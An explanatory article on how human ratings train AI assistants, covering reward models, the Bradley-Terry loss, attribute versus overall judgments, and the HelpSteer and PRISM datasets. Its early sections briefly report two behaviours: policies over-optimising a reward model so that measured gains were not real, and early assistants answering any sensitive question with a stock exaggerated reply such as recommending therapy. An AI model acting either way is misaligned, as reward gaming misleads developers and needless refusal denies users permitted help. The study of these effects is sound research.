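# Attribute ratings and overall preference judgments in training AI assistants

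## How rater judgments become a training signal

An AI assistant starts out as a language model trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. At this stage the model continues a text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B completes a line about the US president in 2006 with George W. Bush's name, then runs on into unrelated web fragments. Developers turn such a model into an assistant through further rounds of training, called post-training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the part of post-training that relies on people's judgments of the model's responses.

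Raters can give one overall judgment of a response, or they can judge it on one or more named attributes, such as correctness, harmlessness or verbosity. Both kinds of judgment go through much the same training process.

### From sampled responses to a trained model

Later work builds on the training method for InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. In Lambert's account, developers first fine-tune the language model on roughly 10,000 examples of questions with good answers, so that it responds like an assistant. They then have it respond to more prompts (33,000 in OpenAI's case), collect raters' judgments of the responses, and use those judgments to fit a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that turns a prompt and a response into a number. Finally, they use reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts to adjust the assistant so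 that its responses score higher.

Developers need the reward model because training produces far more responses than any rating project has the people to read. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic on about 506,000 prompts, 369,000 of which another language model had written.

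During reinforcement learning, the model in training (the policy) receives a prompt and writes a response. The reward model then gives the complete response a single score, which doesn't indicate which sentences raised or lowered it. The learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that responses become more probable if they scored better than expected and less probable if they scored worse.

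Most developers also subtract a penalty from the reward. In the form that Bai and colleagues used,

$$r_{\text{total}} = r - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{initial policy})$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those it started with. The constant $\lambda$ sets the price of moving.

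The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on responses like those the raters saw. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their rater data in half and fitting a reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the policy scored higher on the reward model used in training than on the held-out one, a sign that part of the measured gain was not real. The gap probably understates the problem, since both reward models could share mistakes. Their penalty did little to prevent this. With $\lambda$ at 0.001 and a divergence usually under 100, it usually subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward, and they suspected that they could have left it out.

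RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers also use rewards from programs that check the answer. Language models have taken over much of the rating, although Lambert notes that the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Why the training needs one number

The training algorithm makes each response more or less probable, but separate scores for correctness and brevity don't determine the direction or size of that change until someone decides how to weight them. Suppose response A gets 4 for correctness and 1 for brevity, and response B gets 3 for each. With equal weights, B wins by 6 to 5. If correctness counts three times as much as brevity, A wins by 13 to 12.

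The separate considerations have to be combined, either by a rater giving an overall judgment or by a formula. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow on the sum of a preference score and an average of scores for individual rules. The scores had different ranges, so the team rescaled each by its running mean and standard deviation before adding them. Without that step, the score with the wider spread would have counted for more.

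Merging can also happen in the data, where it is harder to notice. Bai and colleagues trained a single reward model on a mixture of judgments about helpfulness and harm. Nobody had written down a weight for either quality, but the mix of prompts effectively weighted them. Early in the project, many of their policies answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated reply, such as recommending therapy. The team concluded that they had overtrained for harmlessness and undertrained for helpfulness, and partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

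More elaborate schemes still have to combine separate scores. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes Safe RLHF, which maximises a helpfulness reward while holding down a separate safety cost. The balance between the two shifts during training, but each update still depends on some combination of them.

### Two separate choices in the question

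Developers commonly ask raters to choose between two responses, give a single response one overall score, or score it separately on several attributes. These questions differ in scope (whether the rater judges the whole response or one attribute) and in format (whether the rater compares responses or scores each on a fixed scale). Combining scope and format gives a fourth kind of question, which asks the rater to compare responses on one attribute.

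| | Overall | By attribute |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparison** | Which response is better? | Which response is more harmful? |
| **Absolute score** | How good is this response, from 0 to 4? | How correct is it, from 0 to 4? How verbose? |

People tend to forget that raters can also compare responses on a single attribute. Anthropic's 2022 data is at least partly of this kind. Bai and colleagues showed crowdworkers two responses at a time and, depending on the task, asked which was more helpful and honest or which was more harmful. The harm question is plainly a comparison by attribute, although the pairwise labels make it easy to classify the whole dataset as overall preference. The helpfulness question is closer to overall preference, since the instructions used "more helpful and honest" to mean "better".

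An experiment can change both the scope and the format of raters' judgments at once. For example, if a team trains one reward model on five attribute ratings and another on a single overall choice, a difference in the results could come from either change.

The format in which annotators give their judgments also affects the results. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which annotators first rated two responses separately on several five-point scales, then said which they preferred and how strongly. The preferences correlated strongly (0.90) with the difference in helpfulness ratings, but annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that a direct comparison picks up differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to record. That seems right,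 but the 45.5% figure is probably too high because the form offered no option for a tie. Three annotators choosing at random between "slightly better" in one direction and in the other would all agree a quarter of the time.

Comparisons also lose information, because a choice between two responses doesn't record whether both were excellent or both were poor. Jiang and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which comparisons are easier to collect but absolute scores carry more information.

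### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

For comparisons, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the gap is 1 and the probability is 0.73. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

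$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Each training step moves the scores in favour of the chosen response, in proportion to the model's error, which is 0.27 if the rater chose A and 0.73 if the rater chose B.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores. Scores of 102 and 101 produce the same probability and the same loss as 2 and 1, so the scores have no meaningful zero. A score places a response relative to other responses to the same prompt but does not indicate whether any of them is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the model as a local approximation in which the single score represents whatever the raters were attending to in the responses they saw. Using the model does not require believing that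 human values can be reduced to a single scale.

The approximation can be good within its range. Bai and colleagues compared their reward models' predicted probabilities with raters' choices. The predictions closely matched the choices for a model trained on helpfulness alone, and were slightly underconfident for a model trained on both helpfulness and harm.

The basic loss does not depend on how strongly the rater preferred the chosen response. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of including that strength, $m$, which runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". One multiplies the loss by $m$. The other subtracts $m$ from the gap before applying $\sigma$, so a stronger preference requires a wider gap to reach the same loss. In the example above, with A chosen and $m = 2$, multiplying gives a loss of 0.63 and subtracting gives 1.31.

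### Fitting a reward model to ratings

When raters give absolute scores, developers can train a regression reward model to predict those scores directly. The usual loss is the mean squared error over the $K$ attributes:

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\hat{s}_k - s_k)^2$$

Here $s_k$ is the rating and $\hat{s}_k$ is the prediction. If the raters gave a response 3 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity, and the model predicted 2.5 and 2, the squared errors are 0.25 and 1, and the loss is their mean, 0.625. Computing the loss doesn't require a second response. The predictions stay on the raters' scale, so a predicted 4 has the meaning given in the rating guidelines. But if the model has several outputs, the developer still has to combine them into one number.

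Squared error and the Bradley-Terry loss can rank reward models differently. Suppose raters gave response A a 3 for helpfulness and response B a 2. One model predicts 2.4 for A and 2.6 for B, so its squared error is 0.36 per response, but it has the order wrong. Another model predicts 4 and 3, so its squared error is 1 per response, but it has the right order and exactly the right gap. The first model has the lower squared error, while the second has the lower Bradley-Terry loss, 0.31 against 0.80. Since reinforcement learning makes some responses more probable than others, an error in the order does more damage than an error that shifts both scores equally.

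### Measuring agreement and accuracy

Raters disagree, and the raw percentage of matching labels overstates their consistency because two people who guess will also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this for two raters. It is $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than guessing. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons. If chance agreement is 50%, kappa is 0.26.

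Weighted kappa suits graded labels because it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.489 for their raw preference labels. It rose to 0.843 after they kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where even those were far apart, and to 0.878 after they also dropped pairs with no clear winner. Because the higher figures describe the cleaned dataset, 0.489 is the better measure of how much people agree when asked for a preference.

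Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure of agreement that works with any number of raters and with missing labels. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

Researchers usually evaluate reward models trained on comparisons by their accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher. Accuracy depends on how hard the pairs are. One of Anthropic's reward models reached 74% on responses from the project's earliest assistants but 67% on responses from the latest, which were better and so harder to tell apart. For a model that flags something, such as a broken rule, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation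 gives 1.

### Early systems

Attribute labels came into use for assistants at about the same time as RLHF. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google dialogue model for which crowdworkers rated whether each response was sensible, specific and interesting, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each. Other crowdworkers checked responses against a list of safety objectives. A response that failed on sensibleness automatically counted as neither specific nor interesting, so the attributes were not independent. Google used no reinforcement learning. The model generated several candidate responses, discarded those with a low predicted safety score, and ranked the rest by a weighted sum of the three qualities, with sensibleness counting three times as much as either of the others.

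Anthropic's assistant followed within months. Its first batch of data held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one of these qualities did much worse than chance on the other, and largely for that reason they trained one reward model on both. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that the resulting assistant was significantly more harmless than one trained on helpfulness data alone. Sparrow's raters, in the same year, judged one rule at a time, and their judgments were kept separate for longer. Later projects have used both combined and separate judgments. Jiang and colleagues list many reward models with a single output, alongside Safe RLHF, which has separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets began with ratings on several scales and added overall choices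 in 2024. Some developers now score responses against rubrics, which are checklists written for each prompt.

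## What a single overall choice records

A rater who judges one response better than another usually has to weigh some qualities against others. One response might be more accurate but longer and a little riskier to act on. The rater decides whether the accuracy outweighs the length and risk, but the dataset records only which response the rater chose.

### An overall choice as a weighted sum

A simple model of this decision gives each attribute a weight, multiplies it by the difference between the two responses on that attribute, and adds up the results. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns the sum into a probability:

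$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \Delta_k\Big)$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is A's advantage over B on attribute $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that attribute. Raters never state these weights and may not know them. The only assumption is that they choose roughly as if they had computed the sum.

Suppose a rater weights correctness at 0.5, harmlessness at 0.3 and concision at 0.2. Response A is one unit better than response B on correctness and one unit worse on both harmlessness and concision.

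| Attribute | Weight | A's advantage | Contribution to the sum | Chance of choosing A on this attribute alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.5 | +1 | +0.5 | 0.73 |
| Harmlessness | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 | 0.27 |
| Concision | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.27 |

The contributions add up to 0, so the rater is equally likely to choose either response overall. If asked only about correctness, the same rater would choose A with probability 0.73. Someone who sees only the overall choices can't distinguish this pair, in which large differences cancel out, from a pair of nearly identical responses.

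Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, make this point formally, in an appendix that they call an informal analysis. They were training small language models to write fiction, with a frozen copy of the model as the judge, but the algebra applies equally to human raters. They use Fisher information, a measure of how precisely an observation pins down an unknown quantity. With the scale used above, the information that an overall choice carries about the gap on attribute $k$, relative to a choice on that attribute alone, is

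$$\frac{I_{\text{overall}}}{I_k} = w_k^2 \, \frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{p_k(1-p_k)}$$

where $p_o$ is the probability that A wins the overall comparison and $p_k$ the probability that it wins on the attribute alone. For correctness in the example, the ratio is about 0.32, so it takes about three overall choices to learn as much about the gap in correctness as one direct question would reveal. For harmlessness it takes about nine, and for concision about twenty. The weight enters as a square, so minor attributes suffer most. With 13 equally weighted criteria, the number in Motwani and colleagues' fiction rubric, the ratio for each would be about 1/169 when all the comparisons are close. They add that even this flatters the overall choice, because the calculation treats the contribution of the other attributes as fixed, and in practice nobody knows it.

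Whether the loss matters depends on what the developer wants to know. If the aim is to estimate the weighted total, the same formula can favour the overall question. In the example, a developer could split a large group of raters equally among the three attribute questions and combine their answers using the correct weights. The resulting estimate of the total would have about 45% more variance than if all the raters had made overall choices. The developer would also have to know the weights already. (This assumes that raters are equally sensitive to a one-unit gap whichever question they answer, which is unlikely to be exactly true.)

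The fiction experiments gave mixed results. On one benchmark, a model trained on criteria introduced one at a time won 73.9% of comparisons with the model it started from, while a version trained on pairwise comparisons without staged criteria won 69.6%. On a second benchmark, the version without staging scored slightly higher, 82.0 against 80.9. Staging also changes the target during training, so neither result isolates the effect of judging criteria separately.

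### The case for the overall question

The usual complaint about overall judgments is that they don't record the judge's reasons. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, objects that holistic scoring reduces many kinds of quality to one score, with no rationale that anyone could state. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) likewise object that pairwise comparisons don't show which aspects of a response were right or wrong.

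An overall question lets raters record problems that the developer didn't anticipate. If a developer asks only about correctness, harmlessness and concision, raters have nowhere to record that a response was patronising, but they can count this against the response when asked which one is better. They can also settle trade-offs case by case, for example by valuing brevity more in a unit conversion than in an explanation of a diagnosis.

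Overall choices might be expected to help most with expert work, since experts often recognise quality that they struggle to define. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared overall choices with rubric scores, using 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels, with excellent, good or intermediate depth, precision, nuance and so on. Each lawyer scored the three answers against a detailed rubric for some tasks and compared them in pairs for others. The comparisons favoured the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time, and the rubric scores 54.2%, with ties counted as half. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and scoring one answer took 4.7 minutes.

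The rubrics seem to have missed much of what distinguished the answers. On individual criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons between answers from different levels were ties. The supplied rubrics may have been a poor match for the differences that the team had built into the answers. Another possible explanation is that lawyers recognise strategic judgment or persuasive force without being able to list in advance what makes it up. In that case the most experienced lawyers should gain most from the overall question, but its advantage in win rate was smallest among the most senior.

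The better answers also tended to be longer, which complicates the result further. Yang and colleagues collected 300 more comparisons after regenerating the weaker answers to reverse which answer in each pair was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the original advantage above chance was associated with length, assuming that extra length helps the better answer as much as a shortfall hurts it. Removing that share of the advantage would lower the overall win rate to about 56%, barely above the rubrics' 54.2%. This rough calculation is probably too harsh, because thorough legal work often has to be longer and the rubric scores may also partly reflect length.

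The experiment also changed scope and format together, since the lawyers gave absolute scores by criterion but compared whole answers. *CriterAlign* (2026) offers some evidence on which change mattered, although its judges were language models predicting people's preferences between pieces of code. A judge that gave one overall verdict predicted 60.4% of the choices. Methods that scored each response separately on a list of criteria predicted between 47.5% and 50.3%. When the judge instead compared the two responses on each criterion, accuracy rose to 61.8%, about the same as for the overall verdict. The methods drew up their criteria differently, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that much of the lower accuracy came from scoring the responses in isolation.

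### Recovering the weights from many choices

A single overall choice doesn't show the reasons behind it, but developers can estimate the weight of each attribute from many choices if they also measure the attributes of the responses. The weighted-sum formula stays the same. The differences $\Delta_k$ are now known, and a logistic regression finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Developers can use these weights to combine attribute scores into a reward, or to find out what their raters have been rewarding.

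*GeoArena* (2025) applies the method to people's choices between explanations from models that infer a location from an image. The regression includes an indicator for each model, so that a strong model's wins aren't automatically attributed to its style. The weights were 0.526 for length, −0.153 for headers, and −0.117 for bold or italic text. If two explanations were otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit advantage in normalised length would raise the probability of winning from 0.5 to about 0.63.

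The measured attributes can also be closer to what people mean by quality. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) examines preferences between models' explanations of their answers, and finds that correctness, plausibility and completeness are among the best predictors of those preferences. Ranking the models by a single attribute mostly gave the same order as the overall ranking, but on one dataset GPT-3.5-Turbo beat GPT-4 on self-consistency and arithmetic accuracy, which the overall preferences would not have shown.

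A regression can only give weights to attributes that someone thought to measure. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) describes a way to find other attributes in the preferences of model judges. An algorithm first finds recurring differences between paired responses. For each difference, the team gives GPT-5.1 the five pairs that show it most strongly and asks it to describe the difference. The team then checks whether a model using that description can pick the right response in 100 further pairs. This method identifies attributes after the choices are made, so raters need not have agreed on a list beforehand.

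More data does not help separate the effects of two attributes that always rise and fall together. Suppose that every extra unit of length in a dataset comes with an extra unit of correctness. A weight of 0.5 on correctness and none on length then predicts the same choices as a weight of 0.25 on each. Telling these weightings apart requires pairs in which the longer response is less correct, which is why Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths.

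### What people rewarded in PRISM

Researchers can also ask people directly what matters to them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares people's answers with the weights implied by their ratings of AI responses. It uses PRISM, a public dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues gathered from crowdworkers in late 2023. Participants first rated the importance of several attributes of AI responses from 0 to 100. The analysis uses seven of these: factuality, helpfulness, safety, fluency, creativity, diversity of viewpoints and fit with the participant's own values. Participants then held a median of six conversations. At the start of each, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated each response from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 responses from 21 models, rated by 1,396 people.

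These are overall ratings, not pairwise choices. Chen and colleagues nevertheless compared only responses that the same person had rated for the same prompt, so their weights, like those in the Bradley-Terry model, come from differences between responses. They fitted

$$s = \alpha_{\text{conversation}} + \sum_k \beta_k x_k + \mu_{\text{model}} + \pi_{\text{position}} + \varepsilon$$

where $s$ is the rating, each $x_k$ is a feature computed from the response's text, and $\beta_k$ is its weight. The other terms allow for the conversation, the model that wrote the response, its position on the screen and random error. Seven of the twelve features were meant to stand in for the attributes in the survey. For factuality, for example, the team counted numbers and capitalised words. The other five covered things that the survey hadn't asked about, including length, formatting and refusals.

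| Feature | Did the survey ask about a matching attribute? | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Yes (helpfulness) | +3.69 |
| Refusal or AI-disclaimer language | No | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes (fluency) | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases | Yes (safety) | +0.05 |

Length had the largest weight. A longer response can contain more useful material, so this doesn't show that participants liked length for its own sake. Participants also perceived longer responses as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. They gave those attribute ratings after the conversation and only for the response they had rated highest, so part of the link could be explained by a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises the separate ratings. Later in the conversations, when participants rated two responses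 from the same model, the weight on length fell to 1.84.

The responses were also short by present standards, with a median length of 57 words, and a length cap cut off 12.9% of them mid-sentence. A preference for 100 words over 50 is weak evidence that people would want 1,000 words over 500.

The weights changed with the request, which is consistent with raters settling trade-offs case by case. In conversations about controversial topics, the weight on length was 1.68 points higher than in unguided ones, and the penalty for refusal language was 1.18 points smaller. The main model, which used one set of weights throughout, explained about 26% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Some of the rest is noise, and some probably reflects qualities that the twelve features didn't measure.

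#### Stated priorities

If people know what they value, someone who puts unusual weight on factuality should reward factual responses more than other people do. Chen and colleagues tested this by letting each attribute's weight vary with the participant's stated priorities. The result depended heavily on how they measured the attributes. They tried three measures:

- With the features computed from the text, the average effect was 0.00 rating points (standard error 0.09). This is the extra reward for a one-standard-deviation increase in an attribute when a participant's relative priority for it is also one standard deviation higher.
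- With weighted combinations of all twelve features, chosen to predict how participants perceived each attribute, the effect was 0.33 (standard error 0.14).
- With other participants' average perceptions of the model that wrote the response, it was 0.85 (standard error 0.23).

The zero is weak evidence that people lack insight into their own priorities, because the count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relation to how factual participants thought a response was. People who cared about factuality therefore had little reason to reward a higher count. The third measure is closer to what the survey asked about, and its result seems to concern particular attributes, not just generally good models. When the team paired each priority with other participants' perceptions of a different attribute, the average effect was −0.06, compared with 0.93 when the same kind of test used the matching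 attribute.

That measure has advantages, though. It averages over many people, which removes noise, and it describes a model's general reputation, not the response in front of the participant. Chen and colleagues also added the comparison of measures after writing their analysis plan. Their planned test used the text features alone and gave an average effect of 0.09, which they could not distinguish from zero.

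Participants who had asked for shorter answers in written comments from other conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. This held when the team used only comments from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities among the seven attributes added no detectable information about that weight. A developer who wants to know how long responses should be would do better to ask people about length than to infer it from how much they value helpfulness.

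#### Predicting an individual's ratings

Knowing more about a participant barely helped to predict which responses that person would prefer. A linear model with one set of weights for everyone correctly ordered 65.8% of response pairs in conversations held out from training. Written comments from the participant's other conversations and the participant's past ratings of particular models each raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, the largest gain from any kind of personal information. Only the interval for the comments excluded zero, and the team had not corrected it for the dozen comparisons it made. Stated priorities produced no detectable improvement, and adding demographic details and experience with AI lowered accuracy by 0.55 points. Replacing the linear model with a more flexible one, still without personal information, raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

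People may still weigh responses differently despite the small gain. Chen and colleagues estimate that the weight on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. But six conversations are too few to measure one person's weights. When the team estimated weights separately from each half of a participant's conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulated participants with stable differences of the estimated size produced correlations almost as low. More history per person might help, although a later study that invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years also found only marginal gains from fine-tuning models on an individual's preferences instead of everyone's.

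## Scoring each response on several scales

In the PRISM analysis, Chen and colleagues had to infer what people had rewarded from word counts and similar features. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, raters instead scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang, Dong and colleagues built the first of these datasets, described in *HELPSTEER* (2023), because existing preference data didn't specify what made some responses more helpful than others. A model trained on that preference data can learn to favour long responses merely because helpful ones are often long.

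For the first dataset, about 200 raters in the United States scored 37,120 responses, with one rater per response. The raters first took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. An NVIDIA model wrote four responses to each prompt, and raters scored each one independently of the others. Wang and colleagues point out that this scales better than comparison. Scoring takes one set of scores per response, while comparing every pair takes six judgments for four responses and 45 for ten.

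HelpSteer has only one rater per response, so a low score could mean a poor response or a harsh rater, and agreement between raters can't be measured. Its successor, HelpSteer2, has at least three raters per response.

### The HelpSteer2 task

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that about 1,000 raters worked on. Most of the prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Raters skipped any task that contained personal information, required a language other than English or called for programming. For the rest, they read the prompt and scored two responses, one after the other. The guidelines define every point on each scale, and the two ends are roughly as follows.

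| Scale | A score of 0 | A score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses the essence of what the user wanted | Extremely helpful and fully in the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | Entirely wrong, or no attempt at the task | Nothing false or misleading, nothing necessary missing, task fully done |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout |
| Complexity | Language that a child could understand | The language of a specialist, such as a lawyer or doctor |
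| Verbosity | As short as it could be | Particularly long or detailed for what the prompt requested |

A higher score is better only on the first three scales. Complexity and verbosity scores describe a response but don't measure its quality. Verbosity depends on the prompt, so two responses of the same length can get different verbosity scores. Raters also marked each response as pass or fail for safety.

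The guidelines describe helpfulness as the "overall quality rating", so it is an overall judgment expressed as an absolute score. Only the other four scales measure attributes in the strict sense.

Correctness covers completeness and whether the response did the task, as well as factual accuracy. In a worked example from the first HelpSteer guidelines, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. One response only repeats the passage's opening sentence. It gets 1 for correctness, even though the passage supports everything in it. HelpSteer2 raters could tick separate boxes for incorrect information and missing information, but the 0-to-4 score merges the two.

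Wang and colleagues had raters score the two responses one after the other because an early analysis suggested that this gave better-calibrated scores. If one response is much better than the other, a rater who has just read both is more likely to give them very different scores. This makes the scores partly comparative, even though the scale is absolute.

The order of the responses may also have affected their scores. The second response had the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. When the same raters then chose between the responses, they favoured the second by a similarly small margin, 41.6% to 36.5%. Wang and colleagues, who later published those choices, suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters may have been more impressed by the response they read last.

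### Which ratings survived

HelpSteer2 had three raters score each response at first, then added two more if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Samples averaged 3.41 raters, so roughly one in five needed the extra two. HelpSteer2 then kept the three ratings that agreed most. For example, if five raters gave 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4, it would keep 3, 3 and 4.

The data vendor, Scale AI, reviewed every annotation at least twice and removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the team dropped any prompt for which the remaining helpfulness scores differed by more than two points on either response, which removed about 10% of the samples. In total, the team and the vendor threw out about half of all annotations, leaving 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts.

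The table shows agreement between raters at three stages, measured with weighted kappa. The last two columns describe the final dataset.

| Scale | Kappa, first collection | Kappa, after improvements | Kappa, final dataset | Mean score | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 2.87 | n/a |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 2.96 | 0.943 |
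| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 3.64 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 1.70 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 2.00 | 0.060 |

The last filter inflated the final kappa figures for some scales more than others. Because it used disagreement on helpfulness alone, it raised kappa by 0.085 for helpfulness and by 0.078 for correctness, which is closely correlated with helpfulness, but by only about 0.01 each for complexity and verbosity. A filter based on disagreement about verbosity would presumably have raised kappa most for verbosity.

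Most of the improvement came earlier and had several causes. The team clarified cases that had confused raters, such as whether coherence should take earlier turns of a conversation into account, which probably made the ratings better. Keeping the three most similar ratings out of five also raises kappa, but it doesn't improve any individual rating. Two people working independently from the final guidelines would probably agree on helpfulness more than the initial kappa of 0.465 suggests, but less than 0.791 suggests.

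A dataset that leaves out the most disputed responses also offers little guidance on how to handle them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters may disagree because of personal preference, not only because someone misunderstood the task.

Kappa measures how much better than chance raters agree, and on coherence they had little room to do better. Nearly every response was coherent, so the scores bunched near 4, and even randomly paired scores would have been close. The low kappa for coherence therefore doesn't mean that raters were unusually far apart on it. A rough calculation from the kappas and the spread of the scores suggests that two raters typically differed by a little under one point on coherence, and by about the same on helpfulness. Helpfulness has the higher kappa mainly because the responses varied much more in helpfulness.

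### How many qualities the five scales measure

Five scales with five points each allow 3,125 combinations of scores. If raters used every combination equally often, one set of scores would carry $\log_2 3125 = 11.6$ bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice between two responses. The actual amount is much lower because some scores are predictable from others and some hardly vary.

Correctness adds the least information beyond helpfulness. Their correlation is 0.943, so the two scales share about 89% of their variance ($0.943^2$). Predicting the correctness score from the helpfulness score alone would give a typical error of about 0.4 points, less than half a step on the scale.

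In the first HelpSteer dataset, Wang and colleagues used the other four scores to predict helpfulness, and together these explained 73.0% of its variance. They present this as evidence that the attributes give a comprehensive account of helpfulness. But correctness, which had a correlation of 0.853 with helpfulness, would have explained 72.7% by itself. Coherence would have explained 40% by itself, but almost all of that overlaps with what correctness explains.

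Coherence scores in HelpSteer2 average 3.64 on a scale from 0 to 4, so each score can carry at most about 1.1 bits of information on average, less than half of the 2.3 bits that a five-point scale allows. Wang and colleagues conclude that producing coherent responses is no longer a challenge for the stronger models.

Complexity and verbosity are the most distinct from helpfulness. Verbosity's correlation with helpfulness was 0.256 in the first dataset and 0.060 in the second, a drop that HelpSteer2 treats as reassuring for those worried that raters reward length. But a correlation measures only how well a straight line fits. Suppose responses of average length got 4 for helpfulness, slightly long or short ones got 3, and very long or very short ones got 2. With equal numbers of long and short responses, the correlation would be zero, even though length completely determined helpfulness.

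Something like this could explain part of the fall between the datasets. Responses in the first HelpSteer averaged only 497 characters, with a mean verbosity of 1.53, so extra length may often have helped. In HelpSteer2 they averaged 1,493 characters, with a mean verbosity of 2.00, the midpoint of the scale. In a worked example from the HelpSteer2 guidelines, a bare "No" to a yes-or-no question scores 4 for helpfulness, while a correct full sentence scores 3. Raters who followed that example would have penalised unnecessary words.

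The raters' written explanations of their choices also suggest that length and clarity mattered. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, searched the HelpSteer2 explanations for words associated with each attribute and found words about correctness in 67.7% of them, coherence in 66.5% and verbosity in 46.5%. The word lists are loose, since "relevant" counts towards coherence and "detailed" towards verbosity. Still, two responses that both score 4 for coherence can differ noticeably in clarity, and a rater comparing them can choose the clearer one.

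The five scales thus seem to measure one dominant quality, captured by both "helpfulness" and "correctness", plus coherence and one or two aspects of style. The correlations with helpfulness can't show whether complexity and verbosity are separate from each other; that would require the correlation between those two scales.

### Accuracy or a halo effect

Correctness and helpfulness ratings could track each other this closely for several reasons. Wang and colleagues suggest that once responses are all highly coherent, factual accuracy matters more to how helpful they are. On this account, raters judged the two qualities separately and found that they usually went together. The correlation rose from 0.853 to 0.943 between the two datasets as coherence approached the top of its scale, which fits this explanation.

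But some of the rise could be a statistical effect. Helpfulness and correctness scores were more spread out in HelpSteer2, with standard deviations of about 1.27, compared with 0.98 and 0.99 before. If the unexplained variation in correctness had stayed the same, the wider spread alone would have raised the correlation to about 0.91. Using three raters instead of one probably raised it further by removing noise.

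The two scores also overlap partly because of how the guidelines define them. A response that doesn't attempt the requested task gets 0 for correctness, and it will nearly always be unhelpful.

Another possibility is the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike named in 1920 after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's separate qualities were too closely related to be credible. A rater who likes a response overall may give it a high score for correctness without checking the facts. This could easily happen with the HelpSteer2 form, because the same person scores every scale and the guidelines list helpfulness, the overall verdict, first.

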